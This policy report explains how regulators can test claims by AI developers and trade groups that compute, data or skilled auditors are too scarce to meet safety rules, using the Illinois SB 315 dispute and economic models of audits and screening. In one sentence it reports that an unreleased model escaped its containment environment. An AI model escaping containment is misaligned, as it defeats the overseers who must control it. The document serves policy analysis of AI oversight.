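# Verifying claims that compute, data or skilled staff are too scarce for an AI safety measure or limit

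## What a claim of scarcity says and who makes it

A scarcity claim is an objection that nobody could comply with a safety rule because there are too few chips, too little data or too few qualified people. AI companies, their trade associations and governments sometimes make such claims. A legislature that misjudges one either gives up a protection unnecessarily or passes a rule that developers can satisfy only formally, if at all. Scarcity claims are hard to judge because they are often a single sentence that could mean several things, each of which calls for different evidence.

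In 2026, for example, the Illinois legislature was considering SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which requires the largest AI developers to hire an independent third party every year, from 1 January 2028, to audit whether they comply with the act. Bos (2026), in *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, testified against the bill for the trade association NetChoice, writing that developers would have to "hire non-existent auditors" or risk penalties of up to three million dollars.

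Bos made more than one claim. She said most plainly that the auditors do not exist. She also allowed that they could "eventually emerge" but called the timeline unrealistic, which is a claim about 2028 rather than the present, although she denied that she was only asking for more time. She then argued from cost, saying that a dollar spent on an auditor is not spent on research. Finally, she suggested that Illinois commission a study of whether qualified evaluators exist or could realistically come to exist, which is hard to reconcile with her statement that there are none.

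Ten days later, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) asked the governor to block the bill in a letter titled *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026). CCIA, too, wanted the state to determine first "whether qualified and credible auditors exist", and pointed to Virginia, which had ordered a feasibility study. The letter's central sentence, that no "credible or standardized ecosystem" exists for such audits, matches one in the NetChoice testimony almost word for word, so the letter is poor independent confirmation of what Bos said.

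The governor signed the bill on 6 July. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) called the industry's argument weak because auditors have until 2028 to prepare and need only check whether a developer followed its own published safety framework, not whether its models are dangerous. The Korea Times' *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (2026), an opinion article, said that large accounting firms know how to audit a company against stated controls but have yet to combine that method with expertise on frontier models (the most capable ones). It said that specialist evaluation laboratories have the expertise, but that they test models and do not attest to compliance, and many have research ties to the developers they would examine. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argued that evaluation groups such as METR and Apollo Research, together with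 cybersecurity and audit firms, already have much of the expertise, and that the missing part is a system that requires and rewards independent evaluation.

These writers were all looking at roughly the same firms. Much of their disagreement over whether auditors exist comes from defining "auditor" differently. In 2026 there were no auditors in the sense of members of a licensed profession with settled standards, but there were several competent outsiders who could compare a company's conduct with its own published promises.

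### The resources

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes AI development as the work of skilled people who combine data, algorithms and compute. Scarcity claims are about the people, the data and the compute.

Compute means the chips and running time that a developer uses to train, test and operate its models. Vipra and Myers West observed in *Computational Power and AI* (2023) that people use the word for a number of calculations, for the chips alone, or for everything from the chips to the cooling equipment. A claim of "not enough compute" therefore doesn't specify what is short. The unit for calculations is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one step of arithmetic. The unit for hardware use is the chip-hour, which is one chip running for one hour. Illinois uses the number of operations to decide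 whom its AI safety act covers. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, the act defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations, and a "large" developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million.

Developers use compute mainly for training and inference. In training, a model learns from large amounts of data, and a single training run can occupy thousands of chips from start to finish. Inference is running the finished model, which happens every time a user asks it something. One answer takes very little compute compared with a training run, but there are so many answers that inference takes the majority of all AI compute, as Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024. Safety measures can require both inference and training. Testers run a model many times to look for dangerous abilities, and a developer that finds one may have to train the model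 further. This work competes with products and research for chips.

Chips are the easiest of the three resources to check. They are physical objects, a few companies dominate key steps in making them, a large cluster draws a lot of electricity, and a chip in use on one job is not available for another. Data has none of these properties, and anyone who holds a copy can make more. It includes the text and images that models learn from and the material that testers need, such as examples of unpublished software flaws. Before counting skilled staff, the assessor has to decide who qualifies, and the dispute in Illinois shows how much the answer can vary.

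### The parties

The claimant is the laboratory, industry body or government that makes the scarcity claim. The assessor is whoever must decide whether to believe it, such as a regulator, a treaty body, a company's board or an outside auditor. The claim may concern a safety measure or a limit. A safety measure is something a developer must do to reduce risk, such as testing, monitoring or submitting to outside evaluation. A limit is a restriction on the amount of AI development, computing or chip trade. For instance, a state that objects to a cap on computing might say the cap would leave it too few chips for the uses the agreement permits.

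In Illinois, trade associations made the claim of scarcity, and a House committee and then the governor assessed it. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the developers that would have to hire the auditors, backed the bill. Their support is evidence that compliance is possible, but weaker evidence than it might seem, because a rich developer could hire the few available auditors and leave its rivals with none.

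Assessors can be short of staff too. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) looked at a proposed US framework that would require CAISI, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to evaluate each model before release. If CAISI misses a deadline, the developer may release the model anyway, so the requirement's strength depends on CAISI's staffing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) instead proposes that an outside auditor review a developer's confidential information and verify its statements on safety and security. An auditor with that access could check a claim about compute very well, but the Illinois claimants disputed whether such auditors exist. Two California laws may help settle such disputes. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported that the governor signed them in September, one on standards for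 organisations that employ evaluators and one creating a registry of evaluators. Together, the standards and registry could at least let an assessor count the evaluators.

### Four kinds of shortage

Let N be the amount of a resource that the measure needs. Let S be the supply that the claimant could obtain by the deadline, including what it already has, and let C be the part of S that the claimant has committed to other uses. Then:

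- if N is greater than S, the shortage is absolute, and the claimant cannot obtain enough in time whatever it gives up;
- if N is at most S but greater than S − C, it is an allocation shortage: the resource exists or is obtainable, but the claimant has assigned it elsewhere;
- if N is at most S − C, there is no shortage.

Suppose a laboratory has 100,000 chips, can get no more before the deadline, and has committed 97,000 of them to training runs and customers. The safety measure needs 5,000 chips. The shortage is not absolute, because the laboratory has far more than 5,000 chips. But only 3,000 are free, so it can truthfully tell a regulator that it does not have 5,000 to spare. It is unable to comply only if it cannot move another 2,000 chips, about 2% of those it has committed, to the safety measure.

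Recent events suggest that many compute commitments can be changed. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges 'Bubble' Narrative* (2026) reported that OpenAI scaled back Sora, its video generator, to free compute for its core services. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped the closed environment meant to contain it. According to Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, Google's management cut the compute of a team under Noam Shazeer, a researcher the company had paid $2.7 billion to bring back, in favour of another project. Other commitments may be harder to change, because a laboratory may have customer contracts that it cannot break without paying damages, and interrupting a training run can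 waste work. An assessor does better to ask for a list of the commitments, and what would happen if each were broken, than to accept the total.

A shortage caused by how a laboratory allocates its resources can look absolute to the staff who go without. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) reported that OpenAI's researchers apply to top executives for computing "credits". People close to the company told the newspaper that researchers who did not work on language models were often refused credits or given too few to validate their research. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, rejected this account and said that long-term, foundational research still took the majority of the company's compute. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI also declined compute requests from the safety team to which it had publicly promised 20% of its compute.

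A high price is different from a shortage, because the supply a claimant can obtain depends partly on what it will pay. Suppose the laboratory in the example can rent 2,000 more chips in time after all. Then S is 102,000 and S − C is 5,000, so the laboratory can get enough chips but must pay for the extra ones. At an invented rate of $3 per chip-hour, 2,000 chips for 30 days cost $4.32 million. If a claimant says it cannot get the chips when it could get them for that sum, it should tell the assessor the sum.

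Much of the world's AI compute is outside any one laboratory. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. Other customers will have contracted for much of the rest, so an assessor cannot add all of it to S. According to the Hindustan Times article, the hourly price of Nvidia's H100 chip on a one-year contract rose 60% in a year, which is evidence that compute is scarce but also that people are still buying it.

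Outside evaluators also make claims about price. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), one described needing data that exists but that he cannot easily afford. To test properly whether a model can exploit unpublished software flaws, he said, his team would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

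"Not yet" means that the need exceeds the supply at the deadline but won't at some later date. In another case from the Hindustan Times article, the AI start-up Arcee lost a deal for computing capacity when its partner's data centre ran late. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), a scheme for scoring developers' safety commitments, treats timing as part of feasibility and has graders ask whether the science and technology for a commitment will exist by the time it falls due. Timing also matters in Illinois. Bos described the market of May 2026, but developers will need auditors under the act in 2028, nineteen months later at the earliest, and the requirement to hire them gives firms a reason to enter the trade. A count of today's auditors is therefore weak evidence of how many there will be in 2028. If "not yet" is accurate, the natural remedy is a later start, and the claimant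 should be able to propose one.

The claimed need, N, deserves as much suspicion as the supply. In the example, 5,000 chips for 30 days come to 3.6 million chip-hours, which the 3,000 free chips can deliver in 50 days. If the deadline is two months away and the tests are separate runs that can follow one another, the laboratory can finish them without taking chips from its existing commitments. The slower schedule won't work for tests that need all their chips at once, as some do.

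The same distinctions apply to skilled staff, though the calculations are rougher. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, wrote that most of the researchers capable of evaluating frontier systems work for the laboratories that build them, drawn by pay that universities cannot match. This is an allocation shortage for society as a whole, but for a government agency trying to hire those researchers, the problem is a high price.

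Strategic overstatement means describing a shortage as worse than the claimant believes it to be. A claimant can do this by inflating N, leaving what the market offers out of S, or presenting C as fixed. Honest claimants make the same errors, out of caution or because they have not looked, so a wrong figure is not proof of bad faith.

### Claims of abundance

Some claimants gain by exaggerating in the other direction. The GAIN AI Act, a US bill, would have required manufacturers to offer advanced AI chips to American buyers before selling them abroad. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, supported the bill in a statement quoted by Gizmodo. He called the chips "supply-constrained" and argued that every chip sold abroad was one the United States could not use. Nvidia, which sells the chips and stood to lose foreign sales, said there were enough.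 "We never deprive American customers in order to serve the rest of the world," it told Reuters, according to Technology Magazine's *Why is Nvidia Opposing the GAIN AI Act?* Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia also denied that selling the H20, a weaker chip, to China reduced its supply of better chips for American customers. In December 2025, Tom's Hardware reported that lawmakers had left the act out of the defence bill after Nvidia argued there was no evidence that American buyers were failing to get high-end chips on time.

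Here N is the demand of American buyers, and C is what the exporter has promised to customers abroad. A laboratory that wants to escape a safety measure benefits if the assessor thinks S − C is small, while an exporter benefits if the assessor thinks it is large. In January 2026, a US rule required Nvidia to certify that there were enough of its H200 chips in the US before selling them to China. Chinese customers had ordered more than two million of the chips against a stock of 700,000, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Chip Exports To China With Some Conditions*. Carson and Nvidia might both be right if one means the newest chips and the other means an older model, so the assessor has to make each of them specify the chip, the buyers and the date.

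### Where the evidence comes from

A literature search found no paper specifically on how to verify scarcity claims. The closest is *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), which defines verifiable claims as falsifiable statements that evidence and arguments can show to be more or less likely. It also recommends that laboratories measure the computing power used for a single project in great detail. Under this definition, "non-existent auditors" is not yet a verifiable claim, because nobody can say what would refute it. A developer could instead make a verifiable claim, such as "No firm that meets the following criteria will accept an engagement for 2028", and test it by writing to the firms.

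The rest of the evidence comes from work on other problems. Researchers in compute verification study how one party can confirm what another does with its chips, often for use in a treaty. Labour economists have long studied whether employers who report that they cannot find workers could have found them by offering higher pay. Many industries have declared a regulatory standard impossible before it took effect, and some were right. A few recent rules are more directly relevant because they require the claimant to show the shortage. For example, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI excuses a developer from using an independent external evaluator if it has searched for a qualified one and failed to appoint any.

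## Why a claimant might overstate, and when checks make honesty pay

A laboratory that claims a shortage knows how many chips it has, what each is used for and what it would lose by reassigning them. The assessor usually knows very little of this. Economists have studied this kind of information gap since the 1970s in other settings, mainly insurance, lending and the regulation of monopolies. None of the papers below is about AI, so their results apply to scarcity claims only by analogy.

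A developer can gain financially by overstating scarcity. The 5,000 chips for 30 days in the earlier example would cost $10.8 million at $3 per chip-hour. A developer that avoids the tests saves that sum and may also release its model a month sooner, which could be worth far more.

### What a bare statement is worth

Economists call a statement "cheap talk" if making it does the speaker no direct harm, whether or not it is true. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) illustrates when such statements are believable with Sally, a job applicant who knows her own ability when the employer does not. The employer has one demanding job and one undemanding job to fill. If Sally would be bored by a job below her ability and stressed by one above it, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can simply ask her. But if the demanding job pays more and the employer can't easily monitor performance, Sally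 will want that job and claim high ability whether or not she has it, so the employer learns nothing from her claim.

A request for an exemption usually resembles the second case. A developer with thousands of idle chips and a developer with none would both like the exemption, and both can write the same letter. *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT slides on cheap talk (Wolitzky, 2024), gives the general result that if the speaker wants the same one of two decisions whatever the truth is, no information gets through in equilibrium (when each side is responding as well as it can to the other). The assessor should therefore believe what it believed before the letter arrived, and shouldn't treat the letter as evidence that the developer is lying.

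Sometimes the conflict is only partial, as when a developer wants to skip some tests but fears the accident that could follow if it skipped most of them. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that in such cases the speaker in effect divides the possible values into ranges and reports only which range contains the true value. Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the proof that these equilibria exist, but confirmed the theorem.

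Wolitzky's slides include a version simple enough to solve by hand. Suppose a developer truly cannot run some share of the required tests, and the assessor thinks every share from 0% to 100% equally likely. The assessor wants to excuse exactly that share, but the developer wants 10 percentage points more. Precise figures are useless because the developer would add 10 points, the assessor would learn to subtract 10, and the developer would then add 20. But the developer can credibly say "small" when the share is below 30% and "large" when it is above. The assessor responds with the midpoint of the range, excusing 15% or 65% of the tests. A developer that cannot run 20% of the tests wants 30% excused. It truthfully says "small" because its only possible exaggeration, "large", would get 65% excused, which is further from 30% than 15% is.

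If such a developer reports a shortfall of 37%, the assessor should read this only as "large". If the developer wants at least 25 extra points, the assessor can't learn anything even from a report of "small" or "large".

Farrell and Rabin note that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should, and to question each other's statements less. *Modeling Strategic Communication* (Crawford, 2017) describes models in which people start from the literal meaning of a message and reason only a step or two beyond it. In those models, a message can influence the listener even when the speaker's and listener's interests are opposed. So a scarcity claim is probably more often true than the simple theory implies, but an assessor is also more likely to believe a false one.

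Asking a second claimant can help if both know the same fact, such as how many evaluators are available. Wolitzky shows that a listener can sometimes get the truth from two speakers by threatening an outcome both dislike if their reports differ. The threat fails if the speakers agree on a story first.

Documents differ from talk if the claimant can withhold them but can't fake them. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) contrasts models of such verifiable disclosure with models of cheap talk. If a laboratory could easily show records of what its chips were doing last month but chooses not to, the assessor has some reason to suspect that the records would weaken its claim. The suspicion should be mild if the records would also reveal trade secrets.

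### Auditing some of the claims

Checks cost money, so an assessor needs to know how many it can skip. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, considered two parties who share a risk when only one of them sees the outcome. In one of his examples, a firm raises money for a project, and only the firm knows what the project has earned unless it pays for an audit. Townsend showed that, under certain conditions, the best contract looks like ordinary debt. The firm pays a fixed sum, and nobody audits it unless it says it cannot pay.

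For a safety measure, full compliance takes the place of the fixed payment. A developer that runs all the required tests doesn't have to show how many chips it owns, while one that claims a shortage should expect an audit. Baron and Besanko (1984) reached a similar policy in a model of regulated firms, where the regulator audits a firm that reports high costs and orders a refund to consumers if the audit finds lower ones.

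Townsend also showed that randomly auditing some claims can keep everyone honest for less money than auditing all of them, if liars lose enough when caught. His condition is that the party with the private information must expect to do at least as well by telling the truth as by lying. If the claimant cares only about its average gain in money, the condition reduces to a simple formula.

Let G be what a false claim gains if it succeeds, p the probability that the assessor audits it, and F the penalty if the audit exposes it. Assume that audits always find the truth, and that the assessor withdraws the exemption from any claimant it catches. A liar then gains G with probability 1 − p and loses F with probability p, so the expected gain from lying is

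(1 − p)G − pF.

Complying honestly counts as zero on this scale. Lying does not pay when the expression is zero or less, which means that

p ≥ G / (G + F).

Suppose a false claim would gain a developer $50 million, but a liar who is audited would lose that gain and pay a $150 million penalty. To make lying unprofitable, the assessor must audit at least 50/200, or 25%, of claims. If it audited only 20%, a liar could expect to gain $10 million on average.

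Real audits miss some false claims. If an audit detects only half of them, the chance of catching a liar is p/2, so the assessor has to audit 50% of claims to deter lying as well as perfect audits of 25% would. If audits detected fewer than a quarter of false claims, lying would remain profitable even if every claim were audited. The 25% figure also assumes that withdrawing the exemption takes away the developer's gain. A developer that has already released its model may keep the whole gain even after an audit exposes its false claim. The condition then becomes p ≥ G/F, and the share of claims that must be audited, with perfect audits, rises from 25% to 33%.

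A small penalty deters overstatement only if the assessor audits most claims. With the same gain of $50 million and a penalty of $3 million, the largest that NetChoice mentioned in its testimony on the Illinois bill, the assessor would have to audit 94% of claims.

All this depends on claimants believing that the audits will happen. If the threat works, the audits find no liars, and an agency with few staff will be tempted to stop doing them. Banks's *Monopoly Pricing and Regulatory Oversight* models a regulator that sees a monopolist's proposed price before deciding whether to hold a costly hearing. An assessor that decides case by case like this cannot promise a fixed audit rate. Claimants would find it easier to believe in audits chosen by public lottery, and Townsend's paper mentions that bank audits and some tax audits are already partly random.

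### When the audit is wrong about an honest claimant

In the formula, raising the penalty F reduces the number of audits needed. Townsend noted that if the punishment can be severe enough, the audit probability can be close to zero. But he assumed that audits make no mistakes, so an honest party is never punished.

Suppose instead that an audit detects half of false claims and also wrongly rejects 10% of genuine ones. With an audit rate of 50% and a penalty of $150 million, one honest claimant in 20 pays the penalty, an average cost of $7.5 million per honest claimant. The assessor could cut its audit rate to 10% and still deter lying if it raised the penalty to $950 million. It would spend less on audits, but the average cost to honest claimants would rise to $9.5 million, and the one in 100 who had to pay the penalty might go out of business.

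A developer facing those odds may prefer not to report a real shortage. It could run the tests badly and say nothing, which would leave the assessor with worse information than if there were no penalties.

One remedy is to require a second, independent audit before imposing any sanction. If the two audits make their errors independently, only 1% of honest claimants who go through both would be sanctioned, instead of 10%. But the chance of catching a liar also falls, from 50% to 25%, and the assessor would have to audit every claim to keep lying unprofitable. Treating the exemption and the fine separately is probably better. A claimant whose figures are found to be wrong would lose the exemption, but pay the fine only if its own records show that it knew they were wrong. This protects honest claimants from the fine, but liars who keep such evidence out of their records also avoid it.

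### Evidence that tells the two cases apart

An assessor who can't audit everything has to decide what evidence to ask for. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, shows that evidence can fit a claim very well and still prove little. The rule multiplies the odds that the claim is genuine by the probability of seeing the evidence if the shortage is genuine, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claimant is overstating.

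Suppose a developer says it cannot find an evaluator and produces the record of a failed search. Assume that 90% of developers with a genuine shortage could produce such a record, and that 45% of those overstating could too. Among 200 claimants, half of them genuine, 90 genuine claimants and 45 others would have a record. The probability that a claimant with a record is genuine is therefore 90/135, or two thirds. This is only a modest rise from one half, because many developers who overstate can also produce a record.

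A developer can design a search to fail by offering too low a fee, writing criteria that nobody meets, or giving applicants only a week to reply. If the assessor set the fee and the criteria, perhaps only 10% of developers who overstate could still produce a failed search, and the same record would raise the probability that the claim is true to 90%. The value of this evidence therefore depends mostly on who controls the search.

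An assessor learns more when a claimant has no failed search to show. Only 10% of genuine claimants have none, compared with 55% of the others, so the probability of a genuine shortage falls from 50% to about 15%. Requiring a record of a search will therefore weed out careless claims better than it confirms the rest.

The result also depends on how likely the claim was to be genuine before the search, and the accuracy of past industry claims is one guide to that. If only one claim in five is genuine, the original failed search raises the probability to just one third. A second piece of evidence with the same two-to-one ratio would double the odds again if it is independent. Rejection letters from two evaluators are not independent if both turned down the same unreasonable terms.

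If every developer would claim a shortage whether or not it had one, the likelihood ratio is one and the claim doesn't change the odds that the shortage is real. Better evidence would be expensive or impossible for a developer to produce if it were overstating, such as unfilled orders for chips at the market price, placed before anyone had proposed the rule.

### Offering a choice

An assessor can also learn about a claimant's costs by offering it options and seeing which it takes, which economists call screening. *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (Baron and Myerson, 1982) studies a regulator that doesn't know a monopolist's costs. The regulator bases the price and subsidy on the costs the firm reports, and chooses the terms so that no firm gains by misreporting. *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms* (Laffont and Tirole, 1986) studies a regulator that sees what the firm spent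 but not how hard it tried to cut costs.

Lecture slides from ISEG, a Lisbon economics school, illustrate Laffont and Tirole's approach with two contracts. Under the first, a price cap, the firm keeps whatever it saves. The second covers the firm's costs and allows it a set return. The regulator can make the cap demanding because a firm that cannot meet it can choose the second contract instead. An efficient firm picks the cap because it expects to profit from it.

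A similar menu for a safety measure might let a developer either comply in full or take an exemption with costly conditions. Suppose full compliance would cost $50 million for a developer with chips to spare, and $120 million for one that would have to break contracts with customers. If the exemption's conditions cost $80 million, the first developer will comply and the second will take the exemption, so the assessor can tell from their choices, without an audit, which one is short of chips.

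The conditions could be a levy that pays for outside testing, a later release, or a ban on starting large training runs until the developer has complied. The ban is the most promising because it restricts developers that overstate their shortage more than those that don't. A laboratory hiding spare chips would have to leave them idle, whereas one with no chips to spare couldn't have started a large run anyway. The ban would also hurt a laboratory with an allocation shortage that has reserved its chips for the next run, but that laboratory could end the ban by using some of them for the tests. A levy would replace the missing protection only if the money bought tests that somebody can perform.

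Menus have drawbacks. In the example, the developer with the real shortage pays $80 million for a problem that may not be its fault. If the assessor lowers the price below $50 million out of sympathy, both developers will take the exemption. The assessor also needs a rough idea of both compliance costs to set the price between them. And claimants weigh lost time as well as money, so a rich company racing to release its model might pay $80 million to avoid a $50 million test if the test would also delay it by a month and the exemption would not.

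A single rule for all firms is sometimes the best policy. Amador and Bagwell (2022), in *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers*, studied Baron and Myerson's problem for a regulator that cannot pay or collect money. They found conditions under which a simple price cap is best, and others under which the best policy shuts out the firms with the highest costs. An AI regulator that can't subsidise testing could similarly decide that a strict rule with no exemption is worth having, even if a few developers that truly cannot comply have to hold back their models. Whether that is right depends on how dangerous the untested models might be, which the economic model leaves out.

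### What honesty today costs tomorrow

A claimant may hide spare capacity even when it could easily meet today's requirement, because it expects the assessor to ask for more next time. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Conversable Economist's *The Nobel Prize to Jean Tirole* (2014) describes the effect under price caps. A firm persuades the regulator that its costs are high, gets a generous cap, cuts its costs and earns large profits for a few years. When the cap comes up for renewal, the firm must persuade the regulator that costs are high again.

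Laffont and Tirole (1988) analysed the problem over two periods. The regulator sees the firm's costs in the first period, revises its estimate of the firm's efficiency, and sets new terms for the second. *Popular information* on Tirole's Nobel Prize (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2014) explains that a firm that foresees this will work less hard in the first period to avoid stricter terms later.

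A laboratory might find, for instance, that it can run the required tests with half the compute it had budgeted. If it expects the regulator to respond by doubling the tests, it has a reason to keep quiet and continue to describe the tests as a strain. The audit formula accounts for this if G includes future gains. Suppose an undetected false claim saves $50 million this year and, by keeping the requirement low, another $50 million in each of the next two years. G is then $150 million, and with the same penalty of $150 million the assessor has to audit 50% of claims instead of 25%, even if every audit is accurate.

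The textbook remedy is a long-term contract. An assessor could fix the requirement for several years and promise not to tighten it in response to what a claimant discloses. This is hard to do for AI, because tests that are adequate for today's models may miss the dangerous abilities of next year's. It might be more practical to fix the share of compute that developers must use for testing and let the tests change. Developers would then keep the gains from running their other work more efficiently, but they would have no reason to make the tests more efficient. Where no long-term promise is possible, the Academy recommends using weaker incentives and learning a firm's costs gradually, which means accepting some overstatement for a while.

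### Claims that are wrong without being lies

A claimant can also be wrong because it doesn't know its own resources. Baron and Myerson open their paper with a remark by the economist Weitzman that even a firm's own managers and engineers cannot specify its cheapest method of production in advance. A laboratory that has never run a certain kind of test is in the same position. Its engineers may overestimate the compute it needs because running out halfway would be embarrassing, or because nobody has yet tried to make the test efficient.

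Internal politics can produce the same error on a larger scale. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and ten teams. Each team needs 9,000 chips but asks for 10,000 because it expects managers to cut its request. If the managers grant the requests in full, the company's records show every chip as committed, although 10,000 are not needed. Policy staff who then tell a regulator that no chips are free are reporting what the records show, but the teams have overstated their needs to their managers just as a dishonest claimant would to the assessor. Companies know about this problem, and Townsend mentions that corporations use random checks to monitor their own divisions.

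Larger fines for lying won't make this kind of claim more accurate, because the people who make it believe it. It would help more to require a signature from someone with access to measurements of what the chips are doing, rather than records of which team has reserved them. Withdrawing the exemption whenever a claim proves wrong, whatever the reason, would also give senior managers a motive to check the claim before they sign.

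An assessor can tell an honest mistake from strategic overstatement by comparing what a company told different audiences at about the same time. If its managers told investors they had spare capacity in the same month they told the regulator they had none, an honest mistake becomes a much less likely explanation.

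## How past claims of shortage and high cost turned out

An assessor can start judging a new scarcity claim by looking at how earlier ones turned out. The best records are about cost. For some environmental and workplace safety rules, economists have compared the compliance costs that a regulator or an industry expected with the actual costs. These comparisons are relevant to scarcity because what a company can obtain depends partly on what it will pay.

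### Predicted and actual costs

*On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) compares agencies' cost estimates from before a rule took effect with studies done afterwards, for 25 rules. Ten came from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), eight from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), four from California and three from other countries. The researchers searched the literature and asked more than 50 experts for rules that had both an earlier estimate and a fairly detailed later study. Some of the experts were sure that such evidence existed for a particular rule, but the researchers could not find it.

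They called an estimate accurate if the actual cost fell within 25% of it, or within the estimate's own margin of error. By this test the agencies had put the total cost too high for 12 rules, about right for five and too low for two. The researchers could not tell for the other six. (Their abstract says six estimates were too low, but that is the count for cost per unit of pollution removed.)

The total cost of a rule depends on how much it achieves and on what each unit of improvement costs. EPA and OSHA overestimated the unit cost of six rules and underestimated it for another six, so their unit cost estimates had no consistent bias. Total costs were often lower than predicted because the rules achieved less than planned. For example, steel companies spent far less on OSHA's 1976 standard for coke ovens than the agency had predicted, mainly because many did not fully comply. When EPA banned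 the pesticide dinoseb, it expected peanut growers to lose about $70 million in the first year. It then gave growers in several states emergency permission to use another chemical, and they saved about $400,000 a year.

Harrington and colleagues noted that in four of the 12 overestimates, compliance differed substantially from what the agency had assumed. Without those four, the agencies overestimated the total cost of eight of 15 rules, just over half. If an AI developer predicts that a safety measure will be ruinous and then spends little on it, the assessor should check whether the developer carried it out before concluding that the prediction was exaggerated.

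### Whose prediction it was

Later researchers repeated the exercise with other rules. Simpson, then an economist at EPA, reviewed their work in *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (2011). The table gives the counts from four studies, leaving out rules on which the researchers reached no conclusion.

| Study | Who made the predictions | Rules judged | Too high | About right | Too low |
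|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrington and colleagues (1999) | Agencies | 19 | 12 | 5 | 2 |
| US Office of Management and Budget (2005) | Agencies | 40 | 16 | 12 | 12 |
| MacLeod and colleagues (2006) | UK regulators | 8 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Hodges (1997) | Mainly industry | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

The rows are not fully independent, since the budget office took nine of its cases from Harrington and colleagues. The journal version of their study (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) expanded it to 28 rules. Simpson reports that this version found 15 cost estimates too high, three too low and 11 about right, but these add up to 29, so at least one of the figures is wrong.

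Industry's predictions were less accurate than the agencies'. In 11 of Hodges's 12 cases, the prediction was more than double the later figure, although Harrington and colleagues point out that some of the later figures were also predictions. Two studies compared industry and EPA estimates for the same rules. In 1980, the consultants Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett found that industry had overestimated capital costs for four of five rules and EPA had done so for three. In 2002, Anderson and Sherwood found that EPA's estimates of price increases from fuel and vehicle rules were usually too high but closer to the actual increases than industry's.

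The US programme to cut sulphur dioxide from power stations let companies trade permits to emit it. Early industry estimates put the cost as high as $1,500 per ton, but by 1999 a permit for one ton sold for about $150.

An agency's estimate may contain industry's errors too. EPA gets much of its cost data from the companies it regulates, sometimes through their trade association, and its contractors often hire former industry employees. Anyone assessing a claim of scarcity in AI should ask where the figures in a government report came from. If the developers supplied them, the report does little to confirm what the developers say.

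People who want a project approved tend to make the opposite error. Harrington and colleagues cite a study of rail transit in eight US cities, where local officials, who stood to receive federal money, grossly overestimated passenger numbers and underestimated costs. The chip exporter in the earlier example has a similar incentive, because it gains by claiming abundance.

### Whether the estimates are biased

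Simpson argues that a majority of high estimates doesn't prove bias. Suppose nine rules out of ten cost $70 million each, the tenth costs $370 million, and nobody can tell in advance which one that will be. The average is $100 million, so a regulator that predicts $100 million for every rule is right on average but too high nine times out of ten.

Simpson tested for bias by using regression to compare predicted and actual costs for 18 rules from the United States, Canada, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. Unbiased predictions should produce a line with an intercept of zero and a slope of one. He found an intercept of −0.092 and a slope of 0.948, and chance could explain both differences. But the individual predictions were poor. One rule cost almost five times what the regulator had predicted, and another cost less than a tenth of the prediction.

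Simpson warns against drawing strong conclusions from such a small and unrepresentative sample. He used only regulators' estimates, so his result does not rule out that industry exaggerates costs. For scarcity claims, his argument about averages matters more than his regression. If most shortages turn out to be mild but a few are severe, an assessor that dismisses every claim will usually be right, but wrong in the cases where the mistake does the most harm.

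### Why predictions run high

The usual explanation for overestimates is innovation, which regulators rarely allow for because they often have to show that companies could comply using existing methods. OSHA's 1974 limit on vinyl chloride, a chemical used to make plastic, cost companies 20% to 25% of what the agency had predicted, partly because a new process for removing the chemical came onto the market within a year. New methods can be very simple. When US officials were deciding how much of the chemical hexachlorobenzene to allow in cattle, one estimate was that a limit of 0.5 parts per million would mean destroying at least 17,000 animals. After the limit came in, farmers took precautions and only three cows had to be destroyed.

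Some of what looks like innovation under a rule has other causes. Sulphur dioxide emissions fell by about two million tons because railway deregulation made low-sulphur coal cheaper to transport, and because of other changes unrelated to the programme.

Forecasts may also be too high because of how they are made. A company's analyst may quote the price of off-the-shelf equipment because nobody wants to pay for clever engineering before the rule is final. Agencies sometimes estimate the maximum cost on purpose, because an underestimate could embarrass them or weaken the rule in court. Companies complain about estimates that are too low, but nobody has the same reason to complain about high ones, so the high ones go uncorrected. Agencies also often soften a rule late in the process without revising the cost estimate. One study of 12 rules found that regulators had made cost-saving changes to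 all of them during drafting.

An accurate warning can also look false later if the rule is delayed. Harrington and colleagues describe an industry that predicts bankruptcies, wins a delay, uses it to find a cheaper method, and is later cited as having raised a false alarm. If the rule had taken effect immediately, the original estimate might have been about right.

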